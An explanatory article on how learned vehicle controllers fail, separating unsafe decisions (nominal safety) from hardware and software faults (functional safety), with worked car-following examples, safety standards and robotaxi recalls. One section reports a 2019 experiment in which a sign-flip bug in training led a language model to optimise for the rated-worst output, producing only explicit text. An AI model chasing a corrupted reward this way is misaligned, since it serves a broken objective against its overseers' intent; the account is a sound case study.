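# Nominal and functional safety in learned controllers: unsafe decisions versus hardware and software faults

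## How a learned controller works and where it can fail

A learned controller is a control system that gets its rule for choosing actions from training, whereas an older kind of controller gets it from an engineer's equations. Such controllers already drive real vehicles. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Oscillation Dampening*, Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) reported a November 2022 test with 100 cars under learned control on Interstate 24 in Nashville. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) ranks it as the largest field test of automated vehicles for smoothing traffic.

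A learned controller can cause harm in two ways. It can choose a dangerous action even though its hardware and software work as designed, which is a failure of nominal safety. Or a broken component or software bug can corrupt what it senses, computes or does, which is a failure of functional safety. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) set out these terms for automated driving in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Telling the two failures apart requires knowing how a controller turns measurements into actions and how much hardware and software it needs to do so.

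### The control loop and the policy

A controller runs a loop, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues divide into sensing, planning and acting. Sensors measure the surroundings, the planning stage picks an action, and actuators such as brakes and motors carry it out. The sensors then measure the result, and the loop repeats, often ten or more times a second.

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey of the field, write the physical side of the loop in one line:

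$$x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k, w_k)$$

The state $x_k$ describes the situation at step $k$; for a car, this means positions and speeds. The command is $u_k$, and $w_k$ stands for disturbances that the designer cannot predict. The function $f$ represents the physics that turns these three into the next state.

The policy $\pi$ computes the command $u_k = \pi(x_k)$. In a learned controller, the policy is usually a neural network, a chain of multiplications and additions with a simple nonlinear function after each layer. The network multiplies by numbers called weights, which are set during training. Networks for driving tasks are small. *How to Brake?* (2025), a paper on emergency braking among vehicles that follow one another, gives two to four layers as typical. The controller in *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues,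 2024) has four hidden layers of 64 units each. The connections between those hidden layers alone have 12,288 weights, all of which must remain unaltered in memory while the car drives.

The equation $u_k = \pi(x_k)$ leaves out how the controller obtains the state $x_k$. Brunke and colleagues assume direct access to measurements of the state, possibly noisy, and leave aside the problem of estimating it from raw sensor data. That is a sensible way to divide up research, but a real car has only the numbers that its sensors deliver and its computer stores.

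### Training by reward

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm finds the policy's weights by trial and error. The policy starts with more or less random actions, and after each one the algorithm receives a numerical reward. It then adjusts the weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Some trial actions may be unsafe, which is a strong reason to train in a simulator.

The usual mathematical frame is the Markov decision process. It has four main parts:

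- a set of states $s$;
- a set of actions $a$;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, which give the chance of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$;
- a reward $R(s, a)$.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, the sum of all rewards $r_t$, with later ones scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$. Lichtlé and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.999, so a reward fifty decisions ahead still counts for about 95% of its value. Strictly speaking, their process is partially observed, because the car measures only part of the traffic around it.

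Their simulator replayed recorded traffic from Interstate 24, with one learned car and 24 simulated human drivers behind it. Training took about six hours on 90 processors. The reward at each step was:

$$r = -0.06\,\bar{E} - 0.02\,a^2 - 0.6\,[\text{gap outside its limits}] - 0.005\,\frac{h}{v}$$

$\bar{E}$ is the average fuel consumption of the learned car and the 24 behind it, $a$ is the acceleration, $h$ is the gap to the car in front and $v$ is the learned car's speed. The bracket equals 1 when the gap is too small or too large, and 0 otherwise. The last term applies only above a gap of 10 metres and a speed of 1 metre per second. A step outside the gap limits therefore carries a penalty of 0.6, more than three times the 0.18 penalty for the car's hardest permitted braking.

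That formula has no term for a collision. Other designers include one. The car-following reward in *Macroscopic Characteristics of Mixed Traffic Flow* (2026), for example, scores the time left before a crash and the smoothness of the ride, and subtracts 50 points for any collision. A penalty discourages collisions during training but does not rule them out afterwards, so designers who want stronger protection put another component between the policy and the brakes.

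### One car behind another

For example, a trained policy might control a car that is following another on a motorway. The policy receives both cars' speeds and the gap between their bumpers, and outputs an acceleration between −3 and 1.5 m/s². A shield, a small hand-written checker, tests the gap. If the gap is too short, a fallback overrides the policy and brakes the car at 3 m/s². The numbers come from Lichtlé and colleagues, who combine the check and the braking in a single "failsafe".

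Under their rule, the car must brake when the time to collision falls to six seconds. They compute this time as the gap divided by the closing speed, and for caution they overstate the car's own speed $v$ as $v(1 + 4/30) + 1$. When both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), the overstated closing speed is 5 m/s, so the shield requires a gap of 30 metres. If the leader slows to 27 m/s, the required gap rises to 48 metres. At a gap of 40 metres, the car therefore follows the policy's proposal in the first case, but the fallback brakes in the second.

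*Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes another shield, which requires a gap of 3 metres plus the distance the car covers in 1.5 seconds. At 30 m/s that is 48 metres, regardless of the leader's speed. The checker also moves the proposed acceleration to the nearest acceptable value, and applies maximum braking only when it cannot find one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) tested the same basic arrangement some years earlier on a simulated car learning to drive around a block. The car never hit a wall when it had a shield, but was still crashing at the end of the run when it learned without one.

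### What lies beneath the policy

Much of this evidence comes from simulation, where the computer that runs the policy hardly matters, but on a road it does. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports a trained policy that steered a production-level passenger car around an obstacle from about 15 m/s, with the car's electronic stability control switched off. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) lists the equipment that a safety filter relied on in another test car: a satellite and inertial positioning system that delivers 200 estimates a second, an NVIDIA graphics card and an Intel processor. A professional driver tried to force that car out of its corridor at up to 20.8 m/s, a speed at which it travels about ten centimetres between position estimates.

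The car in the example needs at least seven layers beneath its policy, and any of them can let it down.

| Layer | Its work in the car | One way it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Measure the gap and the speeds | Electrical noise on an input line shifts the measured gap |
| Memory | Holds the weights and the latest readings | Radiation flips a stored bit |
| Processor or accelerator | Does the network's arithmetic | A design flaw in the chip gives a wrong result for certain inputs |
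| Operating system | Shares out memory and processor time | A memory leak slows every program until the policy runs late |
| Inference software | Loads the weights and turns readings into an acceleration | A coding mistake scales the gap differently from the way training did |
| In-vehicle network | Carries the command to the brakes and motor | A message arrives late or never |
| Actuators | Produce the braking or driving force | A brake delivers less force than the command calls for |

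Researchers often idealise the bottom row. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) assumes that a vehicle reaches the commanded acceleration instantly, though it acknowledges that real vehicles respond with a noticeable delay. Zhou and colleagues did simulate a weakened actuator. In their hardest condition, a command for full braking produces 4,500 newtons instead of the 6,000 a healthy car would produce, and the car is also 300 kilograms heavier and on a slope. The policy can do no more than command full braking in either case, so the difference in stopping distance comes entirely from the weaker brakes, the extra mass and the slope.

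### Faults, errors and failures

Engineers who build dependable systems distinguish between "fault", "error" and "failure", which everyday language uses almost interchangeably. They mostly follow the definitions in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004). A failure is the event in which the service that a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The definition includes "adjudged" because somebody usually has to work out the cause afterwards.

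Suppose a particle of radiation strikes the car's memory and flips one bit of one weight. The strike is the fault, and the wrong weight is the error. Engineers often call the two together a "bit flip". The size of the error depends on which bit flips. If the weight was 0.5, stored in the common 32-bit floating-point format, flipping the last bit changes it by about 0.00000006, while flipping the top bit of the exponent turns it into roughly $1.7 \times 10^{38}$.

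Until the network uses that weight, the error is latent, meaning that it is present but undetected and has no effect. On the next pass through the network, the huge number drives one unit to the end of its range, and the disturbance can spread through the later layers. If it pushes the proposed acceleration to 1.5 m/s² when the right answer was close to zero, the policy has failed. That failure is an external fault for the shield, following Avižienis and colleagues' description of how problems pass from one component to another.

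Whether the car also fails depends on the shield. With both cars at 30 m/s and 40 metres apart, the shield at first allows the acceleration because the required gap is only 30 metres. The required gap grows as the car speeds up, and after about 0.9 seconds it equals the actual gap, which is then a little over 39 metres. The fallback then brakes, which is unpleasant for the passengers but keeps the car at a safe distance.

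The particle could instead strike the stored gap between the cars. Suppose the leader has slowed to 27 m/s, the gap is 40 metres and the shield ought to brake. If the computer stores the gap as a whole number of metres, a flip in the bit worth 64 turns 40 into 104. The policy and the shield both read the wrong number, so the shield lets through whatever the policy proposes. For an instant this is worse than the damaged weight, but if a fresh measurement overwrites the number a tenth of a second later, the cars have come only about 30 centimetres closer. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors end this way, overwritten or never needed. An error in a weight can last longer, because the computer reads the weight on every pass and may not write it again until the next restart.

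A transient fault passes, but its effects can last. The particle strike was transient, even though the wrong weight could remain in memory for hours, and reloading the weights would repair everything. A memory cell stuck at 1 is a permanent fault because a 0 written to it will still read as 1, however many times the computer rewrites it.

Faults also differ by origin, regardless of how long they last. A random hardware fault is a physical event, such as a particle strike or a component wearing out. Its timing is unpredictable, but engineers can estimate its rate across many devices. A systematic fault is a defect in the design or the code, and it recurs whenever its triggering conditions recur. In a fleet of 100 identical cars, a particle that flips a bit does so in one car, while a scaling mistake in the inference software is present in all 100 from the day of the update. Lundteigen (2026),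 in *Functional Safety*, a university text on industrial safety systems, notes that reliability assessments cannot always include systematic faults. She also writes that engineers in the 1980s hesitated to trust programmable controllers with safety partly because a software fault could stay hidden for a long time before a particular operating condition triggered it.

It can be hard to tell from the outside whether a fault is in the hardware or the software. If a car brakes sharply once, for no visible reason, and never does it again, the cause may be a particle strike, or it may equally be a timing bug that needs a rare combination of inputs and processor load. Avižienis and colleagues class both as intermittent faults because their effects are so similar, and they judge that most of the bugs left in large, complex software are hard to reproduce. Failing to reproduce a fault on the test bench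 is therefore weak evidence that the hardware caused it.

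## The two kinds of safety and how they are defined

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance systems, wrote their paper mainly to propose a mathematical model of careful driving, which they named Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Before presenting the model, they distinguish functional safety, which concerns hardware failures and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the vehicle makes "safe logical decisions assuming that the HW and SW systems are operating error free". They draw this distinction mostly to set functional safety aside, and the rest of the paper deals with nominal safety.

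A proof that a policy always keeps a safe gap assumes that the car's sensors, memory and processor work. If a particle flips a bit in one of the policy's weights and the car crashes, the proof is still correct, because that assumption no longer held.

No choice of action can keep a car out of every crash, since a car with traffic on all sides can do nothing when another vehicle swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore require only that a safe car never cause a crash and that it compensate for reasonable mistakes by other drivers. If a truck runs into the back of a car waiting at a red light, the car's decisions were still safe by this definition.

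The paper puts "bugs in the SW" under functional safety and "bad logic in the code" under nominal safety. Both phrases describe mistakes in a program, so a workable test is to compare the program with its specification. If the specification requires a gap of 48 metres and a programmer types 4.8, the program departs from its specification, so the mistake is a bug and a matter of functional safety. If the specification itself requires 4.8 metres and the program implements that correctly, the logic is bad and the failure is nominal. The test suits hand-written code better than a trained policy, whose weights nobody specified one by one.

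### Necessary but not sufficient

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that functional safety is necessary for a safe vehicle but not sufficient. The earlier car-following example, without its shield, shows why it is not sufficient. The car travels at 30 m/s, 40 metres behind a leader that has slowed to 27 m/s, and the policy responds with its maximum acceleration of 1.5 m/s². If it keeps accelerating, the car hits the leader after about 5.6 seconds, at a closing speed of more than 11 m/s. The sensor readings are correct, the weights are intact, and the motor delivers exactly the acceleration that the policy commands, so better memory protection would not prevent the collision.

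Functional safety is necessary because a car with an excellent policy and a working shield can still crash if its memory is faulty. A single bit flip that changed the stored gap from 40 metres to 104 for a tenth of a second did little harm. But if a defective memory cell holds that bit at 1 permanently, the stored gap shrinks only from 104 metres to 64 as the real gap shrinks from 40 metres to zero. The shield requires 48 metres at these speeds, so it never brakes. The policy also relies on the stored gap, so it drives as if the leader were at least 64 metres away. If the car holds its speed, it hits the leader in a little over 13 seconds.

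Functional safety requires that faults do not create hazards or, in the language of the standards, unreasonable risk. Many faults do no harm, so a car can have faults and still be safe. Since a safe car is one without unreasonable risk from any source, it follows almost by definition that a safe car must be functionally safe.

The relation between the two kinds is easier to see as a sum. For one hour of driving:

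$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no fault})\,P(\text{no fault}) + P(\text{harm} \mid \text{fault})\,P(\text{fault})$$

Better decisions reduce the first term, better components reduce $P(\text{fault})$, and a good fallback reduces $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{fault})$. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault-free car causes one serious crash per billion hours, that a relevant fault occurs once in 100,000 hours, and that one such fault in a hundred ends in a serious crash. Faults contribute about 100 crashes per billion hours and decisions about one. A policy whose decisions caused a tenth as many crashes would lower the total from roughly 101 to 100.1.

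The sum also shows that nominal safety is necessary but not sufficient. The paper makes this point only about functional safety, probably because the car industry already had a standard for faults in 2017, ISO 26262, and the authors thought it covered them well.

### The older and wider meaning of functional safety

Engineers outside the car industry may find the 2017 usage strange, because "functional safety" is an older term with a wider meaning. Its main source is IEC 61508, which the International Electrotechnical Commission published between 1998 and 2000 and revised in 2010. The standard applies to automatic protection systems in any industry and defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on those systems working correctly.

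Some boilers have a sensor that shuts the gas valve when the flame goes out. Engineers who follow IEC 61508 first identify unburnt gas as a hazard, then decide how quickly the valve must close, and later estimate how often the sensor or valve might fail. All of these steps are part of functional safety, so choosing a closing time that is too long is a functional safety mistake even if the valve always meets it.

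ISO 26262, first published in 2011, adapts IEC 61508 to the electrical and electronic systems of road vehicles. It defines a vehicle as functionally safe when "malfunctioning behaviour" creates no hazard that carries an unreasonable risk. Engineers still begin with a hazard analysis, in which they set safety goals and grade them into integrity levels, but malfunctioning now means a failure or unintended behaviour relative to the design intent. A companion standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), states explicitly that the ISO 26262 series assumes the intended behaviour is safe and deals with faults that make the vehicle deviate from it.

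The meanings differ in how they classify a badly chosen shield threshold. At 30 m/s behind a leader at 27 m/s, the shield requires a gap of 48 metres, because it allows six seconds to collision and, for caution, uses a closing speed of 8 m/s instead of the true 3 m/s. If its designers had chosen three seconds and kept the same closing speed, the required gap would be 24 metres, and the shield would let the policy accelerate at 40 metres. Under IEC 61508, this is a functional safety defect because a protection system has the wrong requirement. The classification is less clear under ISO 26262. Its hazard analysis should lead somebody to question the three seconds, but a shield that brakes at three seconds as designed is not malfunctioning. In the 2017 usage, the defect is nominal because the hardware and software do what the designers intended.

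The narrow usage therefore keeps the part of the older discipline that deals with execution and moves decisions about what the protection should do to nominal safety. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that ISO 26262 requires engineers to trace software requirements back to safety goals, so they knew the older discipline covered more than execution. The narrower meaning is convenient for a learned controller because it separates problems that different people solve with different tools. It can also mislead a buyer, because a supplier may truthfully describe a chip as functionally safe, but the buyer learns nothing from that about the policy that will run on it.

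### Sensing limits, misuse and other neighbours

In the sum above, harm without a fault also includes harm from causes other than bad decisions. A working sensor may have too short a range, or a driver may fall asleep while supposedly supervising. ISO's companion standard, ISO 21448, covers both as "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF).

ISO defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk due to "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency can lie in the specification. In ISO's example, an incomplete specification of the headway in adaptive cruise control leaves the car too close to the one in front. An insufficiency can also lie in performance, such as limited perception range, computing power or braking force. Insufficiencies do no harm until a "triggering condition" activates them. An emergency braking system with mediocre accuracy may work for months and then brake because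 it mistakes a particular road sign for a car.

Foreseeable misuse can be direct or indirect. Direct misuse can trigger the dangerous behaviour, as when a driver switches on a motorway system in a town and it fails to react to a stop sign. Indirect misuse makes the outcome worse without causing the behaviour, as when the driver is asleep. ISO excludes deliberate alterations to the vehicle and use intended to cause harm.

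Nominal safety in the 2017 sense is roughly the decision-making part of SOTIF. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing mistakes separately because developers can check a sensing system offline against a large set of recorded scenes, and can reduce its errors by having at least two independent subsystems detect each object. Planning is harder to check offline because other drivers react to what the car does. If a new policy brakes where the old one did not, a recording cannot show how the driver behind would have responded.

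The distinction between SOTIF and functional safety is partly a matter of convention. ISO acknowledges that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults, but treats them separately because the countermeasures differ. For example, brakes that are too weak for a car's speed are a functional insufficiency and a broken brake controller is a fault, even though both cars may need the same distance to stop.

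Robustness, reliability and security also overlap with these ideas, and people often use the words loosely.

Robustness is the ability to keep behaving properly when inputs or conditions vary. ISO lists a lack of robustness among the causes of SOTIF hazards, but a robust policy can still be unsafe. For example, it may consistently follow the vehicle ahead at a dangerous distance of 10 metres in sunshine, rain and fog.

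Reliability is the ability of a part or system to keep working for a stated time. A car whose radar fails every few weeks is unreliable, but it may still be safe if it detects each failure and parks.

Security concerns deliberate attacks. A forged message can put the same wrong number into memory as a randomly flipped bit, but an attacker chooses the number and the moment, and may target the policy and the shield together. Estimates of random failure rates are therefore of little use against attacks. ISO excludes cybersecurity threats from ISO 21448 and covers them in a separate standard, ISO/SAE 21434.

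| Property | What it concerns | A failure in car following |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal safety | Decisions, when hardware and software run without error | The policy reads a 40-metre gap to a slower car correctly and accelerates |
| Functional safety (narrow sense) | Hazards from hardware failures and software bugs | A memory cell stuck at 1 turns a 40-metre gap into 104 |
| Safety of the intended functionality | Hazards from poor specifications, limited performance and foreseeable misuse | Heavy smoke hides the leader from a healthy camera |
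| Robustness | Behaviour under varied inputs and conditions | Slight noise in the speed reading makes the policy alternate between braking and accelerating |
| Reliability | Continued working over time | The radar fails every few weeks and the car has to park |
| Security | Deliberate attacks | An attacker sends false gap readings over the in-vehicle network |

### Standards since 2017

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wrote that no standard existed for the safety of an automated vehicle's decisions. They reviewed the arguments companies were then making for the safety of those decisions and found all of them weak. One argument relied on testing the vehicle on a long list of scenarios. They objected that developers may end up fitting the system to the list, and that passing it is poor evidence that the vehicle is safe in situations not on it.

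In April 2022, IEEE's Working Group for Automated Driving System (ADS) Behavioral Safety published IEEE 2846. Of the documents published since 2017, it comes closest to covering nominal safety. It defines the minimum assumptions that developers must consider, in a set of scenarios, about what other road users might reasonably do.

Those assumptions can determine whether a policy counts as safe. Suppose the car and its leader both travel at 30 m/s, and the car can brake at 3 m/s², so it needs 150 metres to stop. If the leader never brakes harder than 3 m/s², it also needs at least 150 metres, and the car needs only enough gap to cover its reaction time. If the leader might brake at 6 m/s², it could stop in 75 metres, and the car needs another 75 metres of gap. A policy that follows at 50 metres is therefore safe only under the first assumption.

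IEEE 2846 fills only part of the gap. IEEE acknowledges that the standard does not cover perception and prediction errors or guarantee the safety of the overall system. A related document, IEEE 3321-2024, helps developers find and justify values for the assumptions. Even with an agreed assumption about how hard a lead vehicle might brake, developers need separate evidence that a trained policy leaves enough room for it.

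ISO 21448 followed in June 2022, replacing a preliminary version from 2019, and its bibliography includes the 2017 paper. The standard covers much more than decisions and applies to everything from simple driver assistance to full automation. It provides a framework for arguing that a vehicle is safe, with guidance on design, testing and monitoring after release, but it does not specify how safe a vehicle must be. ISO's example of an acceptance criterion is "one accident per X km", and its example of a test target is an endurance run of Y hours, so somebody has to choose X and Y and defend the choice. ISO currently lists the standard as due for revision.

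International rules came last, on 24 June 2026, when the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a parallel text, the Global Technical Regulation, requires a safety management system, validation by simulation, track tests and road tests, and monitoring once vehicles are in use. The manufacturer must also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, for the entire driving task. A 10 June amendment, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, would require the manufacturer to describe how the system responds to failures, for instance through fallback operation or redundancy. The same assessor thus reviews both decisions and faults in the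 same file, which neither ISO 26262 nor IEEE 2846 achieves alone.

The rules still contain little that resembles a driving test. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) reproduces a session report in which Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail criteria. This avoids the overfitting that worried Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, but it makes the rules depend heavily on the quality of each manufacturer's argument and on the people who assess it. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, published by the motoring federation FIA, its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, described the rules as the beginning of a regulatory framework and not as definitive validation of the technology.

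Even basic terms were unsettled a month before the vote. The same session reports describe a proposal from an expert at Sentient Futures to include animals in the definition of "other road user". The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question until July. Engineers can classify a stuck memory cell as a fault without deciding who counts as a road user.

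Published standards now cover a vehicle's decisions, so the sentence from 2017 is out of date. These standards mostly require a well-supported argument that the decisions are safe, and much less often a measured result that would settle whether they are.

### Waymo's recall over freeway construction zones

In the same month as the UN vote, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,871 of its driving systems in the United States. The company describes the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), from the regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

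In Phoenix, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into pre-planned construction zones in one event on 11 April and five more on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars detected and responded to closures. On 18 May, in the San Francisco Bay Area, seven cars drove between the cones marking off a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and its Safety Board decided on 8 June to issue a recall. The company began updating the software on 16 June and had updated every driverless vehicle by 29 June.

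The report attributes the failure to the system "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", not recognising the construction zone, or both. The first explanation describes a nominal failure fairly directly, since the system made an unsafe decision about which danger to prioritise. The report mentions no broken component, and Waymo estimated that all 3,871 systems had the defect, which fits a shared design problem rather than random hardware faults.

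Calling the defect nominal is still an inference, because the field for its cause is blank. If the engineers had specified the right priorities and a programmer had entered them wrongly, the result on the road would look the same, but the failure would be functional. The software remedy does not settle the question, since software updates can fix both bugs and unsafe decisions. NHTSA's (2026) letter acknowledging the recall lists the problem under "software", which does not settle it for the same reason. ABC13 Houston's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) goes further, because "glitch" suggests a malfunction, and software that ranks hazards exactly as its designers intended has not malfunctioned.

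The words "and/or" are also awkward because failing to recognise a construction zone is a sensing problem, which belongs to ISO 21448 and only loosely to nominal safety. Two other recalls from 2026 are easier to classify. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported in May that on faster roads its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that could be impassable. The car had detected the hazard, so the decision was at fault. In July, Zoox recalled the software on 105 robotaxis because it might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). That looks mainly like a limit of perception.

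Waymo's fix for the construction-zone problem addressed both possible causes. The new software recognises the zones better and gives them higher priority relative to other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that it may be in one, which reduces the danger whether recognition or prioritisation failed.

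## Cases that are hard to assign to either kind

Waymo's recall was hard to classify because the public record left out the cause. Some failures are hard to classify even when the cause is known, because they can involve both a software fault and an unsafe decision. Engineers need a test for sorting them that different people can apply in the same way.

### A test based on the definition

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues define nominal safety on the assumption that the hardware and software run without error. One can therefore classify an unsafe action by asking whether it would recur if the same policy ran exactly as specified on faultless hardware. The failure is nominal if it would and functional if it would not.

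The earlier car-following examples are easy to classify. The policy that accelerates 40 metres behind a slower leader would do the same on perfect hardware, so the failure is nominal. The car whose stuck memory cell turns 40 metres into 104 would have braked if the cell had worked, so that failure is functional. A fault induced by an attacker can have the same physical effect and classification as a random fault, but a failure rate no longer describes the risk. *Fault Injection Attacks on Q-Learning* (Slooff, Etim and colleagues, 2026) separates deliberate attacks from studies of reliability.

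The re-run has to recreate the traffic rather than replay the numbers in the car's log. If an engineer feeds the logged gap of 104 metres to a fault-free computer, the car will again fail to brake, and the engineer may wrongly blame the policy. Some policies also choose their actions partly at random, so a single re-run may miss the problem. If a policy takes the unsafe action once in 1,000 tries on average, even 1,000 re-runs have a 37% chance of missing it.

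Many failures require both a fault and a poor decision. Suppose a sensor fault makes the measured speed of the car ahead 1 m/s too high, and the policy is so sensitive to speed that it stops braking. It would not have stopped braking on faultless hardware, so the failure is functional. But a policy that tolerated small errors would also have prevented the failure, just as a car that kept a longer gap might have coped with weak brakes. Classifying a failure as functional therefore means that it needed the fault, but repairing the fault may not be the only remedy or the best one.

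### A reversed sign in the training code

A software bug can cause damage before anyone switches the controller on. A clear example comes from language models. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an attempt to train a language model to continue book passages in a positive and happy tone.

People picked the best of several continuations, and the researchers used those choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score text. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust the language model to earn higher scores. They also penalized it for drifting too far from the original model, which kept the text natural. The penalty depended on the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ.

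For a passage $x$ and a continuation $y$, the best possible policy under this scheme is:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\rho$ is the original language model, $r$ is the score and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The policy gives higher probability to continuations that are likely under the original model and also score well.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training still kept the model close to natural language. In effect, the exponent became $-r/\beta$. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and two continuations that are equally likely under the original model score 1 and −1. The intended policy would choose the better one about seven times as often as the worse one, and the bug would reverse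 that ratio.

People had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the opening passage was innocent. The researchers were asleep while it trained and noticed the problem only after training finished.

The finished model would write the same explicit text on faultless hardware, so the failure is nominal by the recurrence test. But a bug caused the failure, which would normally make it functional.

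Specifying which system is being judged resolves part of the conflict. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe functional safety as the integrity of a subsystem "operating in a safety critical domain". A data-centre computer that trains a driving policy does not operate in such a domain, so on that wording a bug in its code lies outside the car's functional safety. One can also apply the test to the training program itself. With the correct sign, it would have produced a different model, so the program had a functional failure even though the model has a nominal one.

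The usual protections inside a car cannot detect such a bug. Suppose somebody made a similar mistake in the traffic-smoothing reward described earlier and turned the 0.6 penalty for leaving the gap limits into a bonus. That bonus would outweigh the penalty for even the hardest braking, so training would push the policy towards following too closely or falling far behind. Every car in the fleet would then receive that policy. Two processors running it would produce matching outputs, and a memory check would pass because the weights would be the ones that training produced.

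A test of the policy's behaviour would be much more likely to catch such a fault. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the people rating the text should have been able to stop the training, much as Toyota's Andon cord lets workers stop a production line. A hardware fault in the data centre during training can also leave a policy with harmful weights. Under the recurrence test, the resulting failure in the car is nominal too.

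### Weights without a specification

The reversed sign was clearly a bug because the researchers knew which sign they wanted. Nobody knows what value an individual weight should have, so one could argue that the term "software fault" has no meaning inside a neural network.

A software fault is a departure from a specification, but no specification gives the correct value of any individual weight in a network, so the weights have nothing to depart from. A badly behaved network therefore contains no software fault, and any unsafe action it takes on working hardware is a failure of nominal safety.

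Even a perfect policy would not determine the missing values, because many different sets of weights would drive the car identically. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, puts different numbers in the same places in memory but leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of 64 units has about $1.3 \times 10^{89}$ possible orderings, and the traffic-smoothing controller has four such layers.

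Fixing a policy's behaviour by changing a weight does not show that the weight was faulty. An engineer might find that setting one weight to zero stops the policy from accelerating towards a slower vehicle ahead. Changing a weight in the next layer may also stop it. There was never a correct value for either weight, so the engineer has no grounds for calling one the defect and the other a useful adjustment.

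The argument does not cover weights that change after training. If a bit flip alters a weight in the car's memory, engineers can compare it with the trained value and see that it is wrong. The trained values are also the only workable standard for "exactly as specified" in the recurrence test. Anything harmful already in those values counts as part of the policy, so the test will always classify it as nominal.

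Engineers can specify the network's behaviour instead of its weights. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do something similar with their rules for careful driving, which they describe as "agnostic to the manner in which it is implemented". The shield's rule from the earlier example, that the car must brake if it is less than 48 metres behind the slower leader, could be one such requirement. A network that accelerates at 40 metres breaks it as clearly as a hand-written program would. Engineers can then call the whole network defective without identifying a faulty weight, just as a buyer can reject a leaking rubber seal without identifying the faulty molecules.

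The reply is right about the network as a whole, but it complicates the classification. If breaking a behavioural requirement is a software fault, and software faults belong to functional safety, then the policy that accelerates at 40 metres has a functional failure, even though it is nominal under the recurrence test. Almost any bad decision by a network would change from nominal to functional as soon as somebody wrote a requirement against it.

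Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues present their driving rules as a model of nominal safety, so in their usage a policy that breaks the rules violates nominal safety. The most consistent reading is that software runs "without error" when it executes the network correctly, even if the network's decision is unsafe. On that reading, "software fault" keeps its ordinary meaning and applies to the code that loads the weights, prepares the inputs and does the arithmetic. A network that breaks a behavioural requirement is still defective, but the defect belongs under nominal safety.

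Behavioural requirements cover only what somebody thought to write down, and developers often train a policy because they cannot write out good driving in full. A rule about following distance, for example, does not cover a closed lane. Even a simple rule can be hard to check. If a policy reads six numbers, and each can take 1,000 values, there are $10^{18}$ combinations, which would take more than 30,000 years to test at a million per second. Developers must either test a sample or prove that the rule holds for all the combinations at once.

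Even a crude requirement can be useful. The instructions in the 2019 language-model experiment amounted to a crude requirement, since raters were to treat explicit text as strongly negative. Anyone who read a few of the model's outputs would have seen that it broke this rule, while inspecting its weights would probably have revealed nothing.

### The Wuhan robotaxi outage

When a fault triggers a fallback, the fallback also makes a decision, and that decision can be unsafe. On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in Wuhan, China. Police said a preliminary investigation pointed to a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. At least one car stopped in the middle lane of a ring road, with traffic passing on both sides. The doors worked, but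 some passengers were afraid to get out.

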